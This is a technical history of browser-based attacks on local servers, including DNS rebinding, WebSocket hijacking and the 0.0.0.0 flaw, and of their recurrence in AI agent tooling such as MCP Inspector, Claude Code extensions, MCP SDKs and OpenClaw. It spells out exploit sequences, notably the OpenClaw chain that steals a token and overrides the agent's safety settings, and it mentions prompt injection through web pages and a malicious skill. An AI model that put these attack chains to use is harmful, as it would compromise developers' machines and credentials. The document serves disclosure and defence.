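An origin check on the private server may not stop a DNS rebinding attack. Browsers generally leave out the Origin header when a page reads something from its own origin, and many servers accept requests without one so that command-line programs can connect. When the attacker's script submits data, the browser sends the header with the value `http://attacker.example:8080`. A server with a fixed list of allowed origins would reject this. But some servers only check that the origin matches the host name in the request, and in a rebinding attack both contain `attacker.example`.

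The standard defense is to check that host name. Every modern web request has a Host header containing the name and port from the URL, because one server often hosts several sites. After the rebinding, the private server receives a request for `attacker.example:8080`. Scripts can't change this header, so the server can accept only a short list of names, such as `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and the machine's own name, and reject all others. If the attacker's page instead contacts 192.168.1.20 directly, the Host header might be acceptable, but the request goes to a different origin, so the page can't read the reply and an origin check works again.

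Jackson and colleagues note that this is awkward for devices like home routers, which often have no record of the name their owner uses for them. For these, they recommend that the network's DNS service discard any answer that gives a private address for an outside name. They wrote a 300-line program to do this, and several open-source router projects adopted the same defense. A program that serves only its own computer has an easier task, because legitimate clients use only a few names for it, all known in advance.

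### Cross-site WebSocket hijacking

WebSockets gave pages a way to read replies from other origins without manipulating DNS. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the standard for these connections, leaves the server to decide which sites may connect. A server "MAY" use the Origin header to decide, and if it does not validate the origin, "it will accept connections from anywhere". MITRE used almost the same words about AI agents 14 years later. A later part of the standard says more firmly that a server meant only for certain sites "SHOULD" check the header, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation but not an absolute requirement.

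The standard does not prescribe a way to authenticate clients either. The opening request contains a `Sec-WebSocket-Key`, a random value that the browser generates. The server uses this value to prove that it recognized the request as a WebSocket request, but the value is not a password and does not identify the client.

Here is the main part of an opening request from a malicious page to a program on the visitor's computer:

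```
GET /control HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8080
Upgrade: websocket
Connection: Upgrade
Origin: https://attacker.example
```

The first line names the service that the page wants, and the two after the Host header ask to switch from HTTP to a WebSocket. A careful server would handle the request as follows:

1. If the Host header is not one of the expected names, refuse the connection.
2. If there is an Origin header and it is not on the list of allowed origins, refuse with the error code 403 ("Forbidden").
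3. If there is no Origin header, treat the caller as a program other than a browser and go on to the next step. Browsers always send the header when they open a WebSocket.
4. If the caller has the right token or password, accept with the code 101 ("Switching Protocols"). Otherwise, refuse.

The request above fails at the second step. A server that skips the second and fourth steps would accept it.

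Schneider (2013) named the attack in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* after finding the weakness while testing web applications. Schneider's example is an imaginary stock-trading site that sends prices and receives orders over a WebSocket. If a logged-in user visits a malicious page, the page can open its own connection to the trading site. The browser includes the user's login cookie, so the page can watch the user's portfolio and place orders.

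By default, other sites cannot read a server's ordinary HTTP replies, but Schneider noticed that they can read everything it sends over a WebSocket. A developer used to the HTTP rule can easily assume that it covers WebSockets too.

Schneider recommends checking the Origin header and requiring a random token. Some browsers have since stopped sending many login cookies with cross-site requests, which makes websites harder to attack this way. This change doesn't protect a local program that doesn't use cookies and trusts any connection from the computer it runs on.

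The two headers differ between the attacks, so a server that checks only one can miss some attacks. In this table, the target is a program at `127.0.0.1:8080`.

| Attack | Host header | Origin header | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged form submission | `127.0.0.1:8080` | The attacker's site, or `null` | An origin check or a secret token |
| Forged request made by loading an image | `127.0.0.1:8080` | Usually none | A secret token, or not acting on such requests |
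| DNS rebinding | `attacker.example:8080` | None, or the attacker's site | A Host check |
| Cross-site WebSocket hijacking | `127.0.0.1:8080` | The attacker's site, or `null` | An origin check or a secret token |

A secret token protects against rebinding only if the attacker's page can't obtain it. If the server sends the token to any client that requests it, the attacker's page can get it too.

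### Transmission, Logitech Options and Zoom

The file-sharing program Transmission made this mistake. Its background service listened on port 9091 and by default accepted connections only from the same computer. To block forged requests, it gave each client a session number in a reply header and required the client to repeat it. A page from another site could send requests but not read the number.

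Ormandy (2018), in *transmission*, showed that DNS rebinding defeated this defence. Once the browser treated the service as part of the attacker's site, the page could read the session number and send it back. It could then change Transmission's settings so that the program ran a command the attacker chose. Ormandy, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, confirmed that the attack worked in Chrome and Firefox on Windows and Linux. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2018-5702 and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-5702* (2018). Ormandy supplied a patch that checks the Host header against a list of allowed names. Users can turn the check off, which makes the attack possible again.

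Later that year, Ormandy (2018) reported in *Logitech Options Craft WebSocket Server Missing Authentication* that any website could connect to Logitech Options, a program for changing what the buttons on a Logitech mouse do. The program started with Windows and opened a WebSocket server on port 10134 that did not check the origin of connections.

The server only required callers to supply the ID number of a program that the user was running. These numbers are short and the server allowed unlimited guesses, so a page could find a valid one almost instantly. The page could then reconfigure the dial on one of Logitech's keyboards to send any keystrokes, which is usually enough for an attacker to run commands on the computer.

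Ormandy recommended an origin check and a secret that the program would create during installation and store where other users could not read it. SC Media's *Logitech fixes Options bug after delay* reports that Logitech's engineers met Ormandy in September 2018 and said they planned to add origin checks. A release on October 1 did not appear to fix the problem, and Ormandy published the details on December 11. Logitech released a repaired version two days later, and according to Sophos (2018), Ormandy confirmed the fix the same day.

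In the best-known case, Leitschuh disclosed in July 2019 that any website could turn on the camera of a Mac user who had the video-calling program Zoom (*Zoom Zero Day*, 2019). Zoom had installed a small web server on each Mac, and opening a meeting link sent the server a request to join the call. An element on any page could send the same request, with whatever settings the page's author chose (The Register, 2019). The visitor would then join the attacker's meeting, with the camera on unless they had changed a setting. Leitschuh wrote that up to 750,000 companies were potentially exposed, an upper limit based on the companies that used Zoom.

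Zoom first defended the server as "a legitimate solution to a poor user experience problem", because it let people join a meeting with one click. The company changed its mind within about a day and removed the server in an update on July 9. The update did not help people who had already deleted Zoom, since deleting the program had left the server running. On July 10, Apple removed the server from all Macs with an automatic update. Rapid7's *Zoom Video Snooping Security Flaw (CVE-2019-13450)* (2019) also covers a related flaw, CVE-2019-13567, that let attackers run code.

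Checking the Origin header might not have protected Zoom's local server, because browsers usually omit that header when a page loads an image. It would have been safer to follow the rule that Barth and colleagues proposed in 2008, which was to make changes only in response to POST requests and to check where those requests come from. Zoom could also have asked users to confirm before joining a meeting, but this would have added back the click that the server was meant to avoid.

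### The address 0.0.0.0

By 2024, Google had begun to add a general defense to Chrome called Private Network Access. It sorted addresses into public, private and local, and restricted requests from public sites to the other two. Unlike CORS, it was meant to block even simple requests before they were sent.

Lumelsky and other researchers at Oligo Security, an Israeli company, noticed that Google's list of private and local addresses did not include 0.0.0.0. Internet standards do not allow this address as a destination, but on macOS and Linux, unlike Windows, a connection to it usually reaches the computer that makes the connection. The researchers started a test server that listened only on 127.0.0.1, and a page on a public site reached it by sending a request to 0.0.0.0. The flaw, which Oligo named "0.0.0.0 Day", brought back cross-site request forgery against local programs, although CORS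 still kept the page from reading their replies.

An attacker could exploit several programs with a single request. One was Ray, which developers use to spread AI workloads across many processors. Attackers had already broken into Ray servers that their owners had exposed to the internet. Oligo showed that a web page could carry out the same attack on a copy of Ray running privately on a developer's laptop. In the demonstration, the victim clicked a link in an email, which gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Oligo also found that it could run code through Selenium Grid, which automates browsers for testing, and could exploit known flaws in TorchServe, which runs AI models, in the same way.

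Lumelsky blames the common assumption that a local program needs no password or token. Lumelsky praises Jupyter Notebook, a browser-based tool for writing and running code, for requiring a token by default even on the user's own computer.

It is unclear how many websites were contacting 0.0.0.0. Lumelsky cites Google's measurements as showing that 0.015% of websites did so, and estimates that this could be as many as 100,000 of the world's 200 million sites, but 0.015% of 200 million is 30,000. Some of these sites may have been harmless, since websites also contact local addresses for reasons other than breaking in. In 2020, for example, eBay drew attention for checking which ports were open on its visitors' computers, which can help a site recognize a returning visitor.

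Oligo told the browser makers about its findings in April 2024 and published them in August. Google began blocking 0.0.0.0 in Chrome 128 and planned to finish by version 133. Apple changed WebKit to reject requests to the address, starting with test versions of its 2024 operating systems. Mozilla changed the web standard that governs such requests but had no immediate fix for Firefox. Firefox had never restricted access to private addresses, so a malicious page there could simply use 127.0.0.1 instead.

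Blocking 0.0.0.0 closed one gap in Chrome's defense, but Private Network Access was still incomplete, and Google later replaced it with a permission prompt. Until browsers enforced such a rule, each local program had to protect itself by checking the Host header, the origin and a token.

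## 2025: web pages reach AI developer tools

In 2025, developers began running many more local programs that needed these checks, and some of the most widely used ones lacked them. Anthropic had introduced MCP in November 2024. By early 2026, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor all supported it, and it was the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). A developer who tested an MCP server and connected a coding assistant to an editor could have several new programs listening for connections on one laptop.

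These programs were also easier to abuse than earlier targets. To run commands through Transmission or Logitech Options, an attacker had to change a setting or fake keystrokes. AI development tools often start programs or read files as part of their normal work, so an attacker can trigger those actions directly with a forged request. Developers are also valuable targets because their computers tend to hold cloud keys and code that other people will run.

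One design principle in the original Model Context Protocol (2024) specification is that MCP servers should be "extremely easy to build", while the application that contains the model enforces security policy. The core protocol did not yet include authentication. That was reasonable for a server that runs as a child process of the agent and has no open port, but it left servers that use HTTP much more exposed.

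### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. It has two parts, a web interface on port 6274 and a proxy on port 6277 that passes messages between the interface and the server under test. The proxy is necessary because a web page cannot start a local program or exchange text with it directly. When a developer tests a server that runs as a child process, the interface sends the server's start command to the proxy, which runs it.

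Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check whether a request came from the interface. It required no password or token and ran whatever command the request contained. The security company Tenable noticed this while watching the traffic between the interface and the proxy. Its researchers replaced the command with one that waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists this one as *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

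Some developers may not have realized they were running the proxy. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains that developers following the quick-start guide for MCP's Python kit would use a development command that launched the Inspector automatically. Tenable counted more than 38,000 weekly downloads of the Inspector, and other open-source projects included copies of it.

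The proxy listened on all the computer's network interfaces, so anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could send it a command. Lumelsky also found copies that accepted connections from the internet. Even a developer on a private network with a good firewall was vulnerable, because a web page could send the command.

In Lumelsky's demonstration, a script on a public page sent a single request to port 6277 at 0.0.0.0, the address Oligo had used the year before to reach local programs. The proxy then ran the attacker's command. Lumelsky wrote in June 2025 that this address still worked in Chromium and Firefox, so Google had evidently not finished blocking it by Chrome 133 as planned. Tenable's version of the attack did not need 0.0.0.0 because its page contacted 127.0.0.1 directly.

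The proxy's CORS settings allowed every origin, so the page could also read the replies. Stricter settings would have hidden the reply without stopping the command, because a plain request of this kind does not normally need a preflight request. Tenable, however, describes the browser as sending one first and getting permission from the proxy.

Attackers could also reach the proxy through DNS rebinding, because the proxy did not check the Host header. Tenable notes that success depends on the victim's browser and operating system. Rebinding added little while the proxy accepted requests from every origin, but it could have bypassed a fix that changed only the CORS settings.

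Oligo reported the flaw to Anthropic on April 18, 2025. Anthropic replied that another researcher had reported it on March 26 and that a fix was under way. Lumelsky does not name that researcher, who was probably someone at Tenable. Tenable says it discovered the flaw and complains that some coverage omitted its role, but its account gives no date. Anthropic released the fix in version 0.14.1 on June 13, 79 days after the first report and 56 days after Oligo's.

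The new version creates a session token, prints it in the developer's terminal and includes it in the link that opens the interface. A web page can see neither, even after DNS rebinding, unlike Transmission's session number. The Inspector's proxy also now listens only on localhost and accepts only local origins with the interface's port number. Each measure stops different attacks:

| Route to the proxy | Session token | Listening only on localhost | Origin check |
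|---|---|---|---|
| Another computer on the network | Blocks it | Blocks it | Does not help, because the caller can write any header |
| A page that contacts 127.0.0.1 or 0.0.0.0 | Blocks it | Does not help | Blocks requests that carry an Origin header |
| DNS rebinding | Blocks it | Does not help | Unreliable without a Host check |

Browsers do not always send the Origin header, so checking it alone does not close the browser routes completely, although Lumelsky credits the origin check with doing so. Lumelsky also says the new version verifies the Host header, but Tenable's list of changes does not include this. Whether or not it does, the token covers the gap unless a developer turns it off, using a setting with "dangerously" in its name.

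Updating the Inspector once did not always fix every copy on a computer, because developers often install it for the whole machine and some projects keep their own copies. Lumelsky advised upgrading all of them.

### Claude Code's editor extensions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which developers can run in a terminal. Its extensions for code editors let it see things such as which files are open and what errors the editor has found. Each extension runs a small MCP server inside the editor, which Claude Code connects to over a WebSocket.

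Until June 2025, that server accepted connections from any origin and required no authentication. It listened only on localhost, but any page the developer visited could connect to it from the browser. Schneider had described this attack, cross-site WebSocket hijacking, 12 years earlier. The flaw, CVE-2025-52882, has a severity score of 8.8.

The port number varied, so a malicious page first had to find it. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes an attack in which the page tries one port after another. A computer has only 65,535 ports, and browsers at the time showed no warning when a page opened a WebSocket to localhost. Once connected, Datadog's test page used the server's tools to read a file the researchers had placed on the machine.

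The damage depended on the editor. OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, lists these versions and effects:

| Editor | Vulnerable versions of the extension | What a page could read |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor, Windsurf and VSCodium | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 | Any file, the list of open files, what the user selected, and errors and warnings |
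| JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ and PyCharm | 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 | The list of open files, what the user selected, and syntax errors |

A page could run code only in VS Code and related editors, and only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. Datadog's summary mentions "remote command execution" without these conditions, and its demonstration only read a file. Most victims therefore did not face a one-click takeover of their computer. Being able to read any file is still serious, because a developer's files may include cloud credentials that an attacker can use from anywhere.

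Anthropic fixed the flaw by having the extension write a secret token to a lock file on the user's disk. Claude Code reads the token and presents it when it connects. A web page can't read the disk, so it can't present the token. The patch's code was not easily available, so Datadog worked out the fix by comparing the packaged code of the old and new releases.

A token suits this server better than a list of allowed origins because the extension's normal client is a terminal program, which has no web origin. The token also stops DNS rebinding, but it would not stop malware already running under the same user account, which could probably read the lock file as Claude Code does.

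Anthropic released the patch on June 13, 2025, the same day the Inspector was patched, and published the advisory ten days later. It also removed the vulnerable versions from the extension stores. The extensions update themselves, but users had to restart the editor or the extension before the new version took effect.

### What the MCP specification requires

Under the heading "Security Warning", the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of March 2025 states that servers "MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections" as a defense against DNS rebinding. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement in specifications, so this rule is much firmer than the one in the 2011 WebSocket standard, which left origin checks largely to the server. The same warning only recommends that local servers listen on 127.0.0.1 alone and that all servers authenticate their callers.

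It is harder to establish when the rule began. The official page for the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), is dated November 5, 2024 and contains the rule today. But an early copy of that version has no security warning in its section on HTTP, so someone must have added the warning later and kept the old date. This happened by May 2025, when a contributor was already writing code to comply with it. Anyone who built an HTTP server from the specification in its first weeks could have followed every instruction without making the check the rule now requires.

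The November 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification adds that a server must answer with the error code 403 if the Origin header is "present and invalid". A server can therefore accept requests with no Origin header, which is necessary for terminal programs that don't send one. The latest edition, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), dated July 28, 2026, keeps both requirements.

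The MCP specification's origin rule is in its section on HTTP, but Claude Code's extension used a WebSocket, which MCP permits as a custom transport. Custom transports must preserve MCP's message format and the order in which a connection starts and ends, but the specification sets no origin rule for them. The extension's server therefore did not clearly violate the specification, even though it was insecure.

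Another problem is that the rule calls for an Origin check against DNS rebinding, when the standard defense is a Host check. MCP clients send their messages by POST, so a server with a fixed list of allowed origins would still reject the attacker's instructions. But a Host check is more direct and covers every kind of request.

The July 2026 version makes the Origin check more reliable, perhaps unintentionally. It removes the part of the protocol that used GET requests, which are the ones likely to lack an Origin header. It also requires clients to add several custom headers to each request so that network equipment can route it. Servers that reject requests without these headers get some of the protection against cross-site requests that Barth and colleagues described in 2008, but no protection against rebinding.

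### Why the software kits left the protection off

Most people who write an MCP server use one of the official software kits to handle web requests. These kits exist for TypeScript, Python and several other languages. If a kit does not check where requests come from, a typical server built with it does not either.

In May 2025, the GitHub contributor ddworken offered the missing checks for the TypeScript kit in *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec* (2025). ddworken left them off by default to avoid breaking existing applications, and called this "a good first step". The project accepted the change and, in the kit's instructions, told developers to turn on the protection if they ran a server locally (Model Context Protocol, *Merge pull request #565 from ddworken/main*).

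Switching on the protection did nothing unless the developer also supplied a list of allowed hosts or origins. In the code for the older of the kit's two HTTP transports, the Host check compared the whole header, including the port, but the sample list in the instructions contained 127.0.0.1 without a port. A developer who copied the sample could have locked out legitimate clients. If the developer listed allowed origins, the code rejected requests with no Origin header, which would have included requests from many terminal programs. A developer who found that the agent could no longer connect could easily have switched the protection off again.

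The same contributor offered similar code for the Java kit in *Add support for DNS rebinding protections* (ddworken, 2025), where reviewers disagreed about what the specification meant. One asked whether the Host header needed checking, since the specification mentions only Origin. Another argued that checking Origin made no sense because that header can be missing, and that only the Host header mattered. ddworken agreed that the Host check was the most important part, but wanted to keep the Origin check as a second layer that also stops cross-site request forgery.

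They came closer to agreement on whether to enable validation by default. The first reviewer pointed out that the specification requires validation, and favored enabling it even though this would break some applications. ddworken saw a good case for that but wanted to do it in a separate change, coordinated across all the kits. In the meantime, servers built with the default settings remained unprotected.

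The missing default in the TypeScript kit became CVE-2025-66414 on December 2, 2025, about six months after ddworken had proposed the protection. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) gives it a severity of 7.6. The flaw affects servers built with versions before 1.24.0, but only if they use HTTP, run on localhost without authentication and do not have the protection turned on. A malicious page could then use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools or read its data. An attacker gains very little if the tools only report the weather, but can take control of the computer if they run shell commands.

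Version 1.24.0 did not protect every server automatically. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), the new default applies to localhost servers created with a particular helper function. Developers with a custom setup have to add the Host check themselves. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for a later version of the kit, the helper also adds no protection to a server set to listen at 0.0.0.0, meaning on all network interfaces, unless the developer supplies a list of hosts. Such a server also listens on localhost, so a web page can still reach it.

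The kit's new protection checks the Host header, which the specification does not mention. Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation* documents the check, which ignores the port and so avoids the earlier problem with the sample list. The check alone would not stop a page that contacts 127.0.0.1 directly, because the Host header would then be correct. At least one of the kit's transports already had a partial defense against such pages. It rejected messages not labeled as JSON, and a page on another site can't add that label without a preflight request.

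The other official kits had the same weakness, and some took much longer to fix it:

- For Python, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes an identical default, disclosed on the same day as the TypeScript flaw. Version 1.23.0 fixed it.
- The Java kit did not validate the Origin header before version 1.0.0. Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* calls this a violation of the specification, though some web frameworks that developers use with the kit have origin checks of their own.
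- For Go, OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) records the flaw in versions before 1.4.0.
- The Rust kit did not validate the Host header before version 1.4.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559*.
- The Ruby kit checked neither header before version 0.23.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*.

The Go repair handles the case that the TypeScript helper misses. The kit's developers explain on GitHub that it checks the local address on which each request arrives, so it protects connections over localhost even if the server also listens on other interfaces. The protection is on by default, but developers who use the kit can turn it off.

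Some finished products, like the early kits, left protection off by default. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* concerns MCP Toolbox for Databases, which let users list allowed origins but not allowed hosts. Version 0.25.0 added a list of allowed hosts. By default, the program still accepts every origin and host, to avoid breaking existing setups, and prints a warning when it starts.

The developers in these discussions knew about DNS rebinding but left the protection off, mainly because a stricter default would immediately break working servers, whereas an attack was only a possibility. The specification's rule applied to "servers", so kit developers could treat compliance as the server developer's job, and many server developers probably assumed that an official kit already complied. Adding the rule to an already published version also made it easier to miss, because people who had read that page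 had little reason to read it again.

### Playwright's MCP server

Microsoft's Playwright is a library for automating web browsers, and its MCP server lets an agent control a browser. Versions of the server before 0.0.40 did not validate the Origin header, so a web page could use DNS rebinding to send requests to the server and call its tools, according to VulnCheck's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server < 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding*. VulnCheck credits the discovery to Jonathan Leitschuh, who had disclosed the flaw in Zoom's local server in 2019.

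OSV's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) gives a severity of 7.2 and a publication date of January 7, 2026. The score is based on a high impact on availability but a low impact on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating may be too optimistic for some users, since an attacker who controls the agent's browser might be able to open sites where the user is logged in. MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server < 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding*, lists a proof of concept but no attacks.

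### Which side the attacker reaches

In MCP, the client is the part of an agent that connects to servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) groups the TypeScript kit's flaw with client-side flaws, which it attributes to causes such as how AI clients authenticate and handle content from servers. This grouping is misleading about the direction of the attack. According to the advisory, a malicious page in the user's browser sends requests to the local MCP server, which treats the browser as a client and carries them out. The user's real agent plays no part and need not be running.

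He and colleagues do correctly describe the mechanism as a web page reaching a local server. The grouping may have arisen because the kit contains both client and server code. Web developers also use "client-side" for anything on the user's own machine, which is where this server runs.

The flaw CVE-2025-6514 allowed attacks on mcp-remote, a client program that connects agents to remote MCP servers. Shen and colleagues explain that a malicious server could run commands on the user's computer by sending mcp-remote a specially written address during the login process. People can reduce that risk by connecting only to servers they trust. That does not protect them from DNS rebinding, which can let a stranger's web page send commands to a trustworthy server on their laptop.

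## January and February 2026: one click takes over OpenClaw

OpenClaw is meant to run all the time, with access to its owner's messages, files and accounts, whereas MCP Inspector ran only while a developer was testing something. In late January 2026, two security companies independently found that an attacker could take over OpenClaw with a malicious link. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, consists of two separate mistakes. The agent's control page leaked its token, and its gateway did not check the origin of connections.

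### How OpenClaw spread and what it could reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. It soon became Clawd and then Clawdbot, puns on Anthropic's model Claude. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026 at Anthropic's request. It became OpenClaw three days later.

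When the project announced the name OpenClaw, it reported 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where people star a project to bookmark it or show approval. At one point it gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours, according to UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine*. By early March it had 247,000 stars.

Stars don't show how many people ran the program. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) estimated 300,000–400,000 users in early February, based on more than 350,000 downloads from npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript software, and about 27,000 from GitHub. The true number may have been much lower, because people can download a program more than once and automated systems download it too.

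Users give OpenClaw instructions through a messaging app. It also checks for work at regular intervals, so it can read files, browse the web, send email and run shell commands without a new message. Anyone can extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. People gave it their passwords and keys so that it could do these things. One of its maintainers warned on Discord that it was far too dangerous for anyone who did not understand how to use a command line.

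Most users kept the gateway on localhost, according to *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a report by depthfirst, one of the two companies that found the flaw. These users had some reason to think strangers could not reach it.

### The control page sent its token to any address in a link

The control page needs to know which gateway to connect to. In January 2026, it would take that address from a query parameter in the link that opened it. depthfirst's code-analysis software followed the address through three parts of the program:

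| Part | What it did | Why this seems reasonable alone |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Read a gateway address from the link and saved it in the browser | A link can set up the page for a gateway on another machine |
| Startup | Connected to the saved gateway as soon as the page loaded | The user does not have to press a button every time |
| Connection | Put the stored token in the opening exchange with the gateway | The gateway needs the token to recognize its owner |

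Together, these parts sent the token to any server the link's creator chose. OpenClaw copied the server's address from the link into its settings, which made it connect to that server and send the token.

depthfirst considers each part safe in isolation. That is slightly generous to the settings code, which let a stranger's link change a saved setting without asking. But if the page had then waited for the user's approval, or connected without the token, the worst result would have been a control page that could not find its gateway. A programmer checking any one of the three files would have had little reason to object.

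The same-origin policy would have stopped the attacker's page from reading the token, but it did not stop OpenClaw's own page, which had legitimate access to the token, from sending it out over a WebSocket. A page can open a WebSocket to any server that accepts the connection.

The attack could work if the victim had earlier signed in to the control page with the same browser, even if the page was no longer open. Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, explains that the page kept the token in the browser's local storage, which remains after a tab closes. OpenClaw's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), also says the flaw affects only installations whose user had signed in to the control page. Someone who had used the agent only through WhatsApp had no token in the browser to steal.

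According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the page keeps the token only for the current tab's session. If a link opened the page in a new tab, the page would probably have no token to send, even without the other fixes.

### The gateway accepted connections from any website

An attacker can do little with a stolen token unless they can reach the gateway that accepts it. If the gateway runs on localhost, they have to reach it through the victim's browser.

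OpenClaw's gateway did not check the Origin header when a browser opened a WebSocket, so it accepted connections from pages on any site. The default port was publicly known, so an attacker did not have to search for it, unlike with the Claude Code flaw. Branquinho notes that Chrome 144, the current version at the time, did not ask the user for permission before a public page made such a connection.

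The gateway still required the token, and this is why neither mistake was enough to take over a typical installation:

| Gateway | Token leak alone | Missing origin check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On localhost, token required | The attacker has a token but cannot reach the gateway | The attacker's page reaches the gateway, which refuses it without a token | Takeover |
| Open to the internet, token required | The attacker logs in from anywhere | The attacker still needs a token | Takeover |
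| On localhost, no token or password required | The attacker has nothing to steal | The attacker's page gets in directly | Takeover |

depthfirst lists three limits of the token leak by itself. It did not work against gateways on localhost, did not get around the agent's safety features and did not let the attacker run arbitrary code. Only the first really depends on the missing origin check. The token carried the same rights wherever the attacker used it, so someone who logged in to an exposed gateway could have gone on to do everything that depthfirst later did to a local one. The missing origin check mattered because it extended the attack from people who had exposed their gateways to the larger number who had not.

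### From the visit to the takeover

The two companies built slightly different attacks, but both followed this sequence:

1. The victim opens a link to the attacker's page. A vulnerable copy of OpenClaw is running on the same computer, and the victim has signed in to its control page with this browser before.
2. The attacker's page causes the control page to open, using a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
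3. The control page saves that address, connects to the attacker's server and sends it the token.
4. The attacker's server passes the token to a script that is still running in the victim's browser.
5. The script opens a WebSocket to the real gateway on localhost. The browser truthfully reports the attacker's site in the Origin header, and the gateway ignores it.
6. The script presents the token, and the gateway accepts it as the owner.
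7. The script has a command of the attacker's choice run on the victim's computer.

The token's rights covered the agent's own safety settings, so those settings did not contain the attack.

According to depthfirst, all this took milliseconds and required no typing or approval from the victim. Closing a suspicious page would not have helped. But browsers ordinarily stop a page from opening new windows until the visitor clicks something on it, so some victims might have had to click once more.

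The gateway also required each client to sign its login cryptographically. This was a small obstacle because the real control page is itself a browser script, and Branquinho's team wrote another script that produced the same kind of signature.

The two attacks differed in their last step. Branquinho's script sent the agent a message asking it to run a command, which the language model could have refused. depthfirst's script gave the instruction directly to the gateway without involving the model, so a more cautious model would have made no difference.

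The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 because an attacker can exploit it over the internet, without special conditions or an existing account, and gain full control over the victim's data and system. The score would be 9.8 if the victim did not have to open a link.

### Two discoveries in the same week

Both companies found the token leak with AI. Branquinho works for Ethiack, which makes Hackian, an AI system that searches for security flaws. Ethiack set up a copy of OpenClaw and, at 1:21 p.m. UTC on January 26, gave Hackian only the copy's web address. Hackian recovered the control page's original code from a source map, a file developers use to trace compressed code back to what they wrote. It found that a link could change the gateway address, and by 3:05 p.m. it had confirmed that this leaked the token.

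depthfirst's software instead worked from OpenClaw's public source code. It flagged the token leak, after which a researcher found the missing origin check and combined the two. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026) credits the discovery to André Baptista, of Ethiack, and Mav Levin.

Branquinho emphasizes that Hackian worked fully autonomously, which is clearest for the token leak. Hackian also noticed that the gateway used WebSockets, but the account of how the attack reached localhost mostly describes what "we" did, so people probably designed much of that part. Still, an automated system took less than two hours to find whichever of the two mistakes was harder to spot by eye, in a program that hundreds of thousands of people may have installed. Criminals with similar tools could have found it just as quickly.

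Ethiack reported the flaw at 6:02 p.m. on January 26 and submitted a proposed fix the next day. OpenClaw's maintainers added it to the main code on the evening of January 28, about 51 hours after the report. Version 2026.1.29 included the fix. By comparison, Anthropic took 79 days to release its fix for MCP Inspector.

Ethiack's post, which links to the full exploit code, is dated January 29. The official CVE record did not appear until February 1, according to GCVE (2026), and OpenClaw's advisory entered the public databases a day later. Many organizations find vulnerable software by searching for CVE numbers, so their scanners could not have flagged OpenClaw in the first days after the exploit was published.

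The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), dated February 4, reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. It advised users to update, replace their tokens and use a separate browser profile for the control page. Each profile has its own storage, so if the victim opens a malicious link in the everyday profile, the control page it launches has no token to leak.

### MITRE's investigation

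On February 9, MITRE published its investigation of four OpenClaw incidents from the previous two weeks. The team mapped each incident to the ATLAS catalog to find the techniques attackers rely on most, because defending against those would do the most good (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*).

The four incidents were the exposed control pages, the one-click takeover, a web page that hijacked the agent through hidden instructions, and a malicious skill. The malicious skill shows why download counts are poor evidence of safety. A researcher published a skill that made the user's agent contact the researcher's server, and used a script to inflate the skill's popularity. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but its catalog entry for the case records only 16 users who downloaded and ran the skill in the first eight hours.

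The one-click takeover is case study AML.CS0050. MITRE labels it an exercise, meaning that researchers carried it out, and assigns its nine steps to these tactics:

| What happens | Steps | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher writes the script and puts it on a website | 2 | Resource Development |
| The victim clicks, and the script runs in the browser | 1 | Execution |
| The control page sends out the token | 1 | Credential Access |
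| The script connects to the gateway on localhost | 1 | Defense Evasion |
| The script logs in with the stolen token | 1 | Privilege Escalation |
| The script overrides the agent's safety settings | 2 | Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation |
| The script runs a command on the computer | 1 | Execution |

MITRE classifies the connection to localhost as Defense Evasion, treating the loopback address as a defense that the attacker bypassed. OpenClaw's users had relied on that defense, but it had never stopped web pages from connecting.

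MITRE marked the mitigations for three techniques from this case as "Still Under Investigation": the malicious link, the change to the agent's configuration and the escape from its sandbox. For other threats, such as hidden instructions in web pages, it already recommended filtering the model's input and output or having a person approve risky actions.

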